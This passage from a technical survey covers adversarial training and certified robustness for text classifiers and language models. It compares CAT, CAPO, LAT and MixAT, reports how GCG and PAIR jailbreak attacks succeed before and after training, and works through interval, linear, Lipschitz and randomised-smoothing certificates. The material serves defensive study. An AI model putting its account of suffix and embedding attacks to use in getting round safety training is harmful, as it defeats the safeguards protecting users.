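The remainder r shrinks with more steps and greater width, so the loss on the inputs the search finds approaches, or falls below, the best robust risk of any nearby network.

The second inequality holds for any search, even one that always returns the original input. With that search, the theorem would show only that the trained network does well on unaltered inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) extended the convergence analysis to ReLU networks and dropped the extra step that keeps the parameters close to their starting values, but it too relies on very wide networks.

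### When the attacker should maximise something else

Even an exact search may maximise the wrong quantity. Users care whether the classifier makes an error, but errors jump from 0 to 1 and have no useful gradient. Developers therefore train the classifier on cross-entropy, which is smooth, and let the attacker maximise cross-entropy too. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) objects to using cross-entropy for both the classifier and the attacker.

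Suppose a filter sorts messages into harmless, spam and abuse, and the correct label is "harmless". One altered message gets probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, for a cross-entropy loss of 1.08. Another gets 0.48, 0.52 and 0, for a loss of 0.73. An attacker who maximises this loss picks the first message, which the filter labels correctly, and misses the second, which the filter labels as spam.

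Robey and colleagues give the attacker and defender different objectives. The attacker looks for the input on which a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by the most, and the defender minimises cross-entropy on that input. Cross-entropy suits the defender because it is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error. The usual attacker tries to raise this bound, which need not produce an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and reports competitive robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Robey and colleagues also found that their method avoids robust overfitting, in which robustness on new data declines as training continues.

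They conclude that the usual substitution voids all guarantees. That seems too strong when the search is exact, since a true maximum below 0.69 still rules out every error. The objection applies only to losses above 0.69, such as both losses in the example. It also does not apply to a detector with two labels, where cross-entropy always rises as the margin falls, so both attackers choose the same input.

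### Embedding perturbations for text classifiers

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow extended adversarial training to text in 2016 by perturbing a classifier's word embeddings with a single gradient step. They presented the method as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, because the perturbed vectors don't correspond to real words. FreeLB (2020) took several ascent steps and used the parameter gradients from all of them, again mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

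*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such training also stops word-replacement attacks. The researchers trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. On IMDB reviews, four attacks succeeded against the ordinary model 63.8% of the time on average. Two forms of embedding-space training raised this rate to 66.2% and 71.4%. Training on real word replacements lowered it to between 49.2% and 59.5%, and adding reviews translated into another language and back to the training data lowered it to 41.6%.

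Embedding-space training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary text and took about 160 minutes, compared with roughly 1,500 to 1,600 for training on word replacements. Its poor robustness may be partly due to the radius of 0.003, which was probably too small for the ball to contain any other word.

### CAT and CAPO

For generative models, the first adversarial training method to improve robustness against a range of attacks was R2D2 (2024), which trains on real adversarial suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of its objective but moved the search into embedding space, which gave the method that they call CAT. Each safety example has a harmful prompt x, a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. In their experiments y is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The search looks for a perturbation δ of the prompt's embeddings that makes ŷ most likely, and training then minimises:

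E[ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ) ] − E[ log p(yᵤ | xᵤ) ]

The first average pushes the model away from the harmful answer and towards the safe one. The second average is the utility loss, computed on ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ). Without it, a model could minimise the first average by refusing every prompt. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one and set cut-offs to keep training from pushing either safety term too far.

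CAPO, their second method, trains without ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model on the unaltered prompt. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the safe answer over the harmful one. CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With their setting of β = 0.25, the target is h = 2, or odds about 7.4 times the original. The loss rises again if h exceeds the target, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusal.

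R2D2 needs 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO each need 20. Xhonneux and colleagues count about 299 times as many passes for R2D2 as for CAPO over all of training, and their totals imply about 708 times as many for R2D2 as for CAT.

The tests used 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated suffix attack, from 25% to 0%, and that of PAIR, an attack that produces readable prompts, from 40% to 0%. On Mistral-7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's only fell from 90% to 77.5%. Mistral-7B's worst-case robustness on these requests was therefore at most 22.5%, however well it resisted other attacks. The Phi-3-Mini results of 0 out of 40 are statistically compatible with true success rates of up to about 7% for the same attacks.

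The researchers also trained Gemma-2B, a small model, with the CAPO loss but no perturbation, and GCG's attack success rate fell by only 2.5 points. It fell by 62.5 points when they used one ascent step to find the perturbation, and by 52.5 points with the full ten steps. The perturbation clearly mattered, but a more thorough search brought no visible benefit.

Xhonneux and colleagues also checked whether training had only made attacks harder to find, rather than making the models robust. Embedding attacks with no limit on perturbation size broke every model, which suggests that the gradients remained usable. They report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that high would give with four data points, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can stand in for GCG.

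### Latent adversarial training and MixAT

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations inside the network instead of the embeddings at its input. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective for a classifier as

E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ℓ(f(x; H̃), y) ],

where H̃ ranges over a ball around the activations at one chosen layer and λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. The loss on the unaltered input does the job that the utility loss does in CAT. A guarantee over this ball would cover an altered text only if the text's activations at that layer fell inside it, which is hard to check because they depend on all the earlier layers.

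With eight steps, the inner search takes about two thirds of the computation. To save time, He and colleagues run it on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward neurons removed, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. Together with a more efficient way of updating the model, this cuts the computation per training step by 29.6% on average but makes the model moderately less robust. The inequality still holds for a perturbation found this way, but the gap to the true maximum may be wider.

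MixAT (2025) combines embedding perturbations with changes to the text itself, such as paraphrasing the prompt, so it searches around several wordings of a request. This addresses part of the problem that a small ball around one prompt's embeddings contains no other text. MixAT's loss has the same terms as CAT's, including the utility loss, and its running time is comparable.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, compared these methods before adding their own reweighting scheme, WARDEN. They averaged the ASR over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks. Undefended Zephyr-7B had an average ASR of 85.6%. Publicly released versions trained with CAT and MixAT averaged 5% and 1.25%, and a retrained CAPO model averaged 22.6%. On Llama-3-8B, which already refused most attacks, MixAT reduced the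 average from 5% to 3.1%, while a retrained CAT model averaged 6.25%.

### How far the attack results agree

Three groups have measured GCG against two of the same model families before and after CAT:

| Evaluation | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5% → 5% | 87.5% → 17.5% |
| Fu and Wang | 41.0% → 23.6% | 74.6% → 7.4% |
| Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, retrained models | 32.5% → 32.5% | 87.5% → 32.5% |

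The groups used different prompts and training settings, and Fu and Wang used a later version of Mistral, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, CAT appears to remove nearly all of Llama-2's vulnerability to GCG in one evaluation and none in another. A publicly released CAT version of Llama-2 did little better in tests by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, at 30%. Failed attacks only give an upper bound on worst-case robustness, so the least favourable credible result is the safest to rely on.

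The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the test. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 54.3% to 50.7%. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare free-form answers with those of an older model. On this test, CAT reduced Mistral-7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 91.1% to 77.1%. With Fu and Wang's own variant, ER-CAT, Mistral-7B's win rate was 29.1%.

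A utility loss does not reliably prevent excessive refusal either. R2D2 includes one, yet the model trained with it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote in the style of harmful ones. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% of them after CAT and 90% after CAPO.

### Which assumptions these methods meet

| Assumption | CAT, CAPO and MixAT | LAT for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
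| Closed and bounded uncertainty set (Danskin) | Yes, if the radius is finite | Yes |
| Search and training use the same loss (Danskin) | No | Yes, for the adversarial term |
| Exact maximiser (Danskin) | No | No |
| Unique maximiser (Danskin, for a gradient) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loss strongly concave over the set (convergence) | Unproven | Unproven |
| Very wide network trained from random values (convergence) | No, they adapt a trained model | No, it adapts a trained model |

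The mismatch between losses is specific to the methods for generative models. CAT's search makes one harmful answer, ŷ, more likely, while its training loss also includes the probability of the safe answer. A perturbation that leaves ŷ unlikely but makes the model abandon its refusal for another harmful answer could have a high training loss, and the search would not target it. Even an exact solution of CAT's inner problem would therefore not meet the conditions of Danskin's theorem for CAT's training loss. Xhonneux and colleagues left an attack on the safe answer to future work, and noted that running both searches would take more computation. Robey and colleagues also use two objectives, but they choose the attacker's so that it finds classification errors, and CAT has no comparable result.

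When the embedding ball is very small, the loss inside it is nearly linear, so a single search step may come close to the true maximum. The success of one-step CAPO fits this explanation. But a ball that small usually contains no other text's embedding, so even an exact maximum would not cover an altered prompt.

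## Certificates from computed bounds on the worst-case loss

Adversarial training lowers a number that is at most the worst-case loss. The reverse strategy is to compute a number B that is at least the worst-case loss, and to train the network to lower B:

max over x′ in U(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ≤ B(θ, x, y)

If B is below 0.69, no member of U(x) can produce a wrong label, so the decision at x has a certificate. This proof doesn't require the exact search for the worst input, which is hard. But B may be so far above the true maximum loss that the proof fails even for a robust classifier.

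### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute B is interval bound propagation (IBP). It gives every number inside the network a lower and an upper limit, and works out each layer's limits from those of the layer before. Researchers first used it on image classifiers, and two groups adapted it to text in 2019. For an attacker who may swap each word for one on a list, the calculation runs as follows:

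1. At each position, take the embeddings of the original word and its permitted substitutes. For each coordinate, record the smallest value l and the largest value u. These limits form a box around the permitted words.
2. An affine unit computes a·z + b from inputs z that lie between l and u. Its output lies between m − r and m + r, where m = a·(l + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − l)/2. Here |a| is the weight vector with every minus sign removed.
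3. A ReLU unit never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).
4. At the output, give the correct label its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. The cross-entropy loss on these scores is B.

In the second step, m is the output at the centre of the box and r is the furthest the output can move from there. If the limits going into a layer contain every value that can occur, so do the limits coming out. This holds for every layer, so B is a true upper bound. The propagation takes about as much computation as running the model twice, even for a film review with 10³¹ permitted versions.

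Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that language models need. The product of two uncertain numbers lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their lower and upper limits. A softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and attention layers use it to set how much each word counts. A weight is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

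### A safe decision that intervals cannot certify

A tiny example network has two inputs, x between 1 and 3 and y between −1 and 2, and one hidden unit, h = ReLU(2x − y). Its margin is h − 2x + 2.5, and a positive margin means a correct decision.

The quantity 2x − y ranges from 2 − 2 = 0 to 6 + 1 = 7, so IBP gives h the interval [0, 7]. The term −2x has the interval [−6, −2]. Adding the lower limits gives 0 − 6 + 2.5 = −3.5, and adding the upper limits gives 7 − 2 + 2.5 = 7.5.

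The true range is much narrower. Since 2x − y is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing and h equals 2x − y. The margin is then 2.5 − y, which runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the decision is safe for every permitted input. The interval [−3.5, 7.5] contains the true range, as a sound bound must, but it also contains negative values, so it gives no certificate.

A margin of −3.5 would require x = 1 in the hidden unit and x = 3 in the term −2x at the same time. IBP cannot rule this out because it stores only the limits of h, not how h depends on x.

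### Training a network to have tight bounds

A developer can change the network until the bound becomes useful. Jia and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound:

(1 − κ) L(θ, x, y) + κ B(θ, x, y)

The weight κ and the size of the boxes both started at zero and grew during training. Each propagation rule has a gradient, so ordinary training methods apply. The group tested the result on IMDB film reviews and SNLI, a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

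| Model and data | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Attention model, SNLI | Normal | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Attention model, SNLI | Random substitutions added | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Attention model, SNLI | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |

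The attack was a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined candidate texts. True worst-case accuracy on the same test texts lies between the figures in the last two columns. For the IBP-trained IMDB network, these figures are less than one point apart, so a stronger attack could lower accuracy by less than one point. For the SNLI model trained on random substitutions, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. The attack results alone would put this model three points behind the IBP-trained one.

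The low certified accuracies in the other rows may come from loose bounds as well as real weakness, because IBP can certify almost nothing about a network that wasn't trained for it. As part of training, Jia and colleagues passed each word's standard embedding through an extra trained layer before drawing the boxes, so that permitted substitutes would fill their box more closely. Without that layer, they could not get certified accuracy above 52.2% on development data.

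IBP training lowered the IMDB network's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained network reached only 86% on its training data, less than the normally trained network scored on new reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. IBP training also took two to four times as long as normal training. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

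Jia and colleagues found that a seemingly easier way to get a guarantee, giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding, would destroy too much information. Chains of near-synonyms would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one class containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Comparing the bound with an exhaustive check

The other 2019 study, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), allowed up to three typing errors in a sentence, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key. A sentence had at most about 1.4 million possible versions, so the study could check every one and measure true worst-case accuracy directly.

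A box around each position cannot express a budget of δ changes, so the researchers used a different shape. List every sentence that differs from x by one change, and write the embedding of each as x + d. Then stretch each change by a factor of δ, which gives the points x + δd, and take the convex hull of these points and x. For δ = 3, a sentence with changes d₁, d₂ and d₃ at different positions is the average of three stretched points:

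x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = ⅓[(x + 3d₁) + (x + 3d₂) + (x + 3d₃)]

It therefore lies inside the hull. The first affine layer's smallest and largest outputs over the hull occur at its corners, so the program evaluates the layer at each corner and takes the smallest and largest results. It uses ordinary intervals for the remaining layers.

The comparison below is for shallow character-level convolutional networks on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The HotFlip attack uses gradients to choose replacements.

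| Training | Unaltered text | Under HotFlip | Every permitted version checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The adversarially trained network resisted HotFlip but remained vulnerable to other typing errors. On the attack results alone, it looks slightly better than the IBP-trained network. Attack results were a much better guide for word substitutions, where the attacker had less to search (the largest set had only 5,136 members). There the difference between the networks nearly disappeared, and the exhaustive check gave 74.6% for adversarial training and 76.5% for IBP training.

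The last column gives certificates obtained by enumeration. Huang and colleagues found that IBP gave comparable results for networks trained with it, but very loose bounds for other networks. Embeddings that place synonyms closer together shrank the hull and raised the share of sentences that IBP could verify, by as much as 33 percentage points for a normally trained network.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes for transformers

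Tighter methods track some of the dependencies between the numbers inside a network. A linear relaxation bounds each unit from below and above by linear functions of earlier units. In the example with x and y, the ReLU is always active, so both functions are 2x − y. Substituting this into the margin cancels the 2x and leaves 2.5 − y, which is enough to give a certificate.

The method loses precision when a ReLU's input may be either negative or positive. If the input z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bound is (z + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, although the ReLU outputs 0 there. For the lower bound, any line αz with α from 0 to 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects the margin the method can prove. If y in the example may go up to 2.2, then 2x − y may be as low as −0.2. The lower bound h ≥ 2x − y (α = 1) still proves a margin of at least 0.3, while h ≥ 0 (α = 0)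 proves only that the margin is at least −3.5.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended linear relaxation to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The method substitutes linear bounds backwards through the network to get a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input embeddings. The formula for linear classifiers then gives the minimum of this bound when each perturbed embedding can move within a ball of radius ε, subtracting one term for each perturbed position. The certified radius is the largest ε tried for which this minimum stays positive.

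Attention makes the substitution harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For p between l₁ and u₁ and q between l₂ and u₂, Shi and colleagues use the linear lower bound

pq ≥ l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂.

The difference between the two sides is (p − l₁)(q − l₂), which is never negative, so the bound is sound. At worst, the difference equals the product of the two intervals' widths, so looseness from earlier layers multiplies. Every position's output also depends on every position's input, and tracking all these dependencies backwards is slow. Shi and colleagues instead bound the attention layers in a forward pass, which reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor of the text's length. Their bounds were still much tighter than those of plain IBP.

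Zonotopes also track shared dependence. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, x = 2 + e₁ and y = 0.5 + 1.5e₂. The hidden unit is then 3.5 + 2e₁ − 1.5e₂, and the term −2x is −4 − 2e₁. The e₁ terms cancel in the margin, leaving 2 − 1.5e₂, which again ranges from 0.5 to 3.5.

DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, applies zonotopes to transformers. Nonlinear steps add new noise symbols, so the verifier has to reduce their number to stay fast. DeepT also enforces the constraint that softmax weights sum to one, as *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) explains. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter linear bounds for softmax. With these bounds, a verifier could certify significantly more images in small attention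 networks than with the older ones, and the bounds also helped on a sentiment transformer.

These certificates usually cover balls around embeddings. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest radius it can certify, and suggests that this can relieve concern about synonym substitutions inside the ball. However, the ball may be too small to contain any synonym.

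### Lipschitz certificates for inserted and deleted characters

Intervals need a fixed number of positions, but insertions and deletions change the length of a text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid the difficulty by bounding how fast the margin can change with each edit. A Lipschitz constant G for the margin is a number such that

|margin(x) − margin(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′).

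A text with margin g then keeps its label for up to g/G edits, rounded down. If G = 1 and the margin is 2.7, the certified radius is two characters. Computing this radius takes a single run of the model.

To obtain G, they multiply one constant for each stage of a convolutional network. For a network with one convolutional layer:

G = ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ × M(K) × M(E)

- M(E) is the largest change that one edit can make to the embeddings. Inserting or deleting a character changes them by at most the length of the longest embedding, and replacing one by at most the greatest distance between two embeddings.
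- M(K) belongs to the convolution, which slides a window of q positions along the text. Each character passes through the q slots of the window, each with its own weight matrix, and M(K) is the sum of the norms of these matrices.
- The last factor compares the output weights of the correct label y with those of a competing label ŷ.

ReLU units cannot increase a distance, so they add no factor. Between layers, the sequences contain vectors instead of characters, so the method measures change with a generalised edit distance. Dropping a vector adds its length to this distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two.

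Normal training on SST-2, a version of the film-review sentences, produced networks with constants between 129 and 2,850, and no sentences could be verified for them. The researchers so divided each layer by its own constant during training, which holds G at 1 or below. This reduced accuracy on validation data from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. They also tried adding a penalty on G to the loss. With a heavy penalty, one network came to give almost the same output for every input, so 55.7% of sentences could be verified for it, far more than for the properly trained networks.

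The bound itself also greatly understates robustness. On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best network had a certified accuracy of 38.8% at one edit. Checking every edited text, up to 85,686 for a single item, gave a true figure of 62.1%. At two edits, certified accuracy was 13.9%, while accuracy under the strongest attack was 46.5%. But the bound took about a hundredth of a second per text to compute, whereas the exhaustive check took 29 seconds at one edit and was too slow to run at two.

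### Growth bounds

Growth-bound training also limits a network's sensitivity. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is an upper bound on the slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j across the input domain. If the embeddings change by δ, output i changes by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. Training adds the sum of M's entries to the loss.

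A second paper adds curvature. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound the second derivatives by a tensor T and state that

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The paper claims that S-GBT's formula yields tighter certified robustness, but for the same matrix M its bound cannot be tighter than the first sum alone. The first sum is already a valid bound, and the second is never negative. A curvature term helps when the first sum uses the actual slope at x. For F(z) = z² on [−1, 1], with z moving from 0 to 0.1, the true change is 0.01. The slope at 0 is zero, so the actual slope plus the curvature term gives 0.01. The largest slope on the interval is 2, so the first-order growth bound gives 0.2 and S-GBT's formula gives 0.21.

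Penalising curvature might still produce a more robust network, and the reported results look strong. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, the paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network, 23.4 points above the earlier method, but this figure is accuracy under an attack called PSO. Neither growth-bound paper reports a certified radius or how many texts its inequality certifies. Counting those texts would require comparing the bound with each text's margin.

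The comparison with the earlier method also appears uneven. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts that their network had already classified correctly, whereas Bouri and Saoud describe a random sample of test texts. The newer network gets only 63.3% of unaltered Yahoo texts right, so its 90.7% amounts to about 57% of all texts, compared with 67.3% for the earlier method. The same adjustment reverses the reported gain for both architectures, on both datasets and under all three attacks.

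Two further details limit what the inequality could certify. For the BiLSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions, Bouri and Saoud compute the bound only for the last step in each direction. This bounds how strongly the network responds to the last word read and to its memory of the other words, but not how strongly earlier words affect that memory. They also report 90.6% accuracy under attack for a model that uses BERT to produce its embeddings. The growth bound for that model starts from BERT's output, so nothing limits how far a replaced word can move that output.

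Among the certified results for changes to real text, the figure for Huang and colleagues comes from exhaustive checking, and the figure for Fake-News, a set of news articles, comes from only 50 texts.

| Work | Model | Data | Unaltered text | Certified accuracy | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Convolutional | IMDB | 81% | 74.2% | A listed substitute for every word |
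| Jia and colleagues | Bag of words | SNLI | 79% | 72.7% | A listed substitute for every word of one sentence |
| Huang and colleagues | Convolutional | SST | 74.2% | 73.1% | 3 neighbouring-key errors |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One-layer convolutional | AG-News | 74.8% | 38.8% / 13.9% | 1 / 2 character edits |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One-layer convolutional | IMDB | 74.6% | 31.4% / 5.9% | 1 / 2 character edits |
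| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One-layer convolutional | SST-2 | 69.7% | 18.7% / 1.8% | 1 / 2 character edits |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One-layer convolutional | Fake-News | 98.0% | 91.3% / 75.3% | 1 / 2 character edits |
| Bouri and colleagues | Convolutional | IMDB / Yahoo | 79.4% / 63.3% | Not reported | None stated |
| Bouri and colleagues | BiLSTM | IMDB / Yahoo | 88.4% / 66.4% | Not reported | None stated |

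The attacker in the edit-distance rows may insert, delete or replace any character, so the lower figures there do not mean that Lipschitz bounds are worse than interval bounds in general.

### Why attention, depth and length loosen the bounds

Intervals lose information quickly in a softmax. Suppose an attention layer averages two words whose values are both exactly 1, and each word's score can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The output is always 1, because the weights add up to one. But IBP bounds each weight separately, to [0.12, 0.88], and so allows any output between 0.24 and 1.76. With 100 words, the range is 0.14 to 6.9. DeepT removes this error by enforcing the sum, but if the values also vary, the problem of multiplying two uncertain quantities returns.

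The errors compound with depth. Two layers that each turn (a, b) into (a + b, a − b) together give (2a, 2b), so if a and b start between −1 and 1, each output lies between −2 and 2. IBP doubles the limits at each layer, which gives −4 to 4. Every further pair of layers doubles the error again, and after 24 layers the intervals are 4,096 times too wide. Linear bounds and zonotopes would be exact here because they track a and b, but they lose some precision at every ReLU, product and softmax. Huang and colleagues expected IBP to loosen with depth for this kind of reason. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, an LSTM, which passes information through one step per word, reached 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, while the convolutional network reached 74.2%.

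How a text's length affects certification depends on how much the attacker may change. A longer text is harder to certify if every word may change, because more uncertain inputs enter each attention layer. But it can be easier to certify if the attacker is limited to one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the AG-News items they could verify averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others, probably because one character matters less in a longer text.

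Lipschitz certificates are hard to obtain for transformers for a different reason. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, because the products inside it grow without limit as the inputs do. A certificate would require either a changed architecture or a Lipschitz bound that holds only near a given text. It would also require a bound on how much a character edit can change the tokeniser's output.

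### Model size and generated text

The size of a certified model means little without the size of its uncertainty set. As ε shrinks to zero, the intervals shrink to single points, and the computed margin approaches the true one. Ignoring rounding errors and memory limits, IBP can therefore certify a correct decision by a model of any size within a small enough ball, but that ball may contain no other text. A useful comparison requires uncertainty sets that contain real alternatives to the original text.

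The networks in the table that meet this condition are small. The AG-News network of Abad Rocamora and colleagues has about 150,000 weights in its convolutional layer, and a language model with 7 billion parameters is more than 40,000 times larger. Transformer verifiers handle a more modern architecture, but *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* considers only encoders, the type used in classifiers such as BERT.

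All of these bounds apply to classifiers. In 2019 Jia and colleagues called it an open question whether IBP could give useful bounds for tasks such as translation, where the output is text. Label invariance would require proving that the answer never changes. For a 100-token answer from a model that always picks the most likely next token, that means proving 100 separate decisions, each against every other token in the vocabulary. Output safety allows the answer to change, but the verifier would then have to bound the combined probability of every text that the judge classifies as harmful.

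In principle, the same propagation rules could give a narrower bound, an upper limit on the log-probability of one fixed harmful answer. CAT's inner search is designed to raise this log-probability, which is an ordinary output of the network. A low limit would prove that no perturbation in the set makes that wording likely, but it would not rule out an attacker obtaining the same content in other words.

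## Certificates from altered copies of the input

Interval and Lipschitz bounds are calculated from the network's internals, and they quickly become too loose to be useful for large models. Randomised smoothing instead runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and decides by the average output. An attacker who changes a few tokens affects only some of the copies, which limits how far the average can move. The proof uses only the model's outputs, so it works for both a small classifier and a commercial model behind an API. The guarantee covers only the averaged system, and the model inside it may be as fragile as before.

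### The worst model that fits the average

Let f(z) be the model's output on a copy z, between 0 for "harmless" and 1 for "harmful", and let p(z | x) be the probability that the random alteration turns x into z. The smoothed output is

g(x) = Σ f(z) p(z | x),

and the system flags x if g(x) is at least a threshold τ. A developer can measure g(x) for a given prompt. A certificate requires the lowest value of g(x′) over every x′ within distance d of x, which is hard to find when f is a large network.

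Chen and colleagues replace this with an easier problem, in which the adversary chooses the model as well as the text. If p is the measured value of g(x), the problem is:

min over x′, min over f′ of Σ f′(z) p(z | x′), subject to Σ f′(z) p(z | x) = p

Here f′ can be any function with values between 0 and 1 that has the measured average on the original prompt. The real model is one of these functions, so its smoothed output at any permitted x′ can't be lower than this minimum. If the minimum is at least τ, the decision has a certificate.

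This is a robust optimisation problem that adds uncertainty about the model to uncertainty about the text. The extra uncertainty makes the problem easier to solve. For the common kinds of noise, every x′ with d changed tokens gives the same minimum, so there is no need to search through the possible texts.

### A masked prompt

Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens. Each copy keeps 5 of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. The detector flags 90% of the copies, so p = 0.9. The system decides by majority, so τ = 0.5.

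If an attacker changes one token, the change is visible in 5/20 (0.25) of the copies. The token is masked in the rest, so those copies are identical to ones made from the original prompt, and the detector's output on them is the same. At worst, the detector flagged every copy that showed the original token and flags none that show the new one. The flagged share then falls from 0.90 to 0.65, which is still a majority, so the decision is certified against one changed token.

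If the attacker changes two tokens, both are masked with probability (15/20) × (14/19) = 0.553. At least one is visible with probability 0.447, which leaves a flagged share of only 0.453 and no certificate. The calculation for larger changes is similar:

| Tokens changed | Chance that at least one is visible | Lowest possible flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.453 |
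| 3 | 0.601 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.718 | 0.182 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.871 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0 |

A real detector might still recognise the request from the other visible tokens and lose much less than this. The average of 0.9 does not show whether it would, so the proof has to cover the worst case. The certified radius also depends heavily on the threshold. It is 1 for a majority vote but would be 6 for a system that flagged any prompt whose flagged share was at least 0.02.

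### Packing the knapsack

For other kinds of noise, Chen and colleagues solve the minimisation over models as a knapsack problem. Each copy z is an item with weight p(z | x) and value p(z | x′), and f′(z) is the fraction of the item packed. To pack a total weight of exactly p with the least value, the adversary takes items in order of their ratio of value to weight, lowest first.

With masking there are only two ratios. Copies that show an original token the attacker has replaced have ratio 0, because the attacked prompt cannot produce them. Copies that hide every changed token have ratio 1. In the example with one changed token, the adversary places a weight of 0.25 on copies with ratio 0, where it adds nothing to the probability under the attacked prompt, and the other 0.65 on copies with ratio 1, where it counts in full.

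Noise that replaces tokens with other tokens produces more ratios. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C. The noise keeps each token with probability 0.5 and replaces it with each of the other two with probability 0.25. The attacker changes one A to B, and p is again 0.9.

| Token at that position in the copy | Weight | Value | Ratio | Weight packed | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
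| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The smoothed output cannot fall below 0.80. If the noise instead masked each token with probability 0.5, the lowest possible value would be 0.40. Replacement noise gives a higher bound here because both prompts can produce every copy, so the adversary has no copies that count towards the original prompt's smoothed output but not the altered prompt's.

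Chen and colleagues prove that replacement noise gives a certified radius at least as large as masking does for the same p, if the noise is not too strong for the size of the vocabulary. The advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows. With the 50,257-token vocabulary used in their experiments, the minimum in this example is about 0.40001.

The same packing argument gives the standard bound for Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied this bound to image classifiers in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed output at distance d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and a majority vote, the certified radius is 1.28σ.

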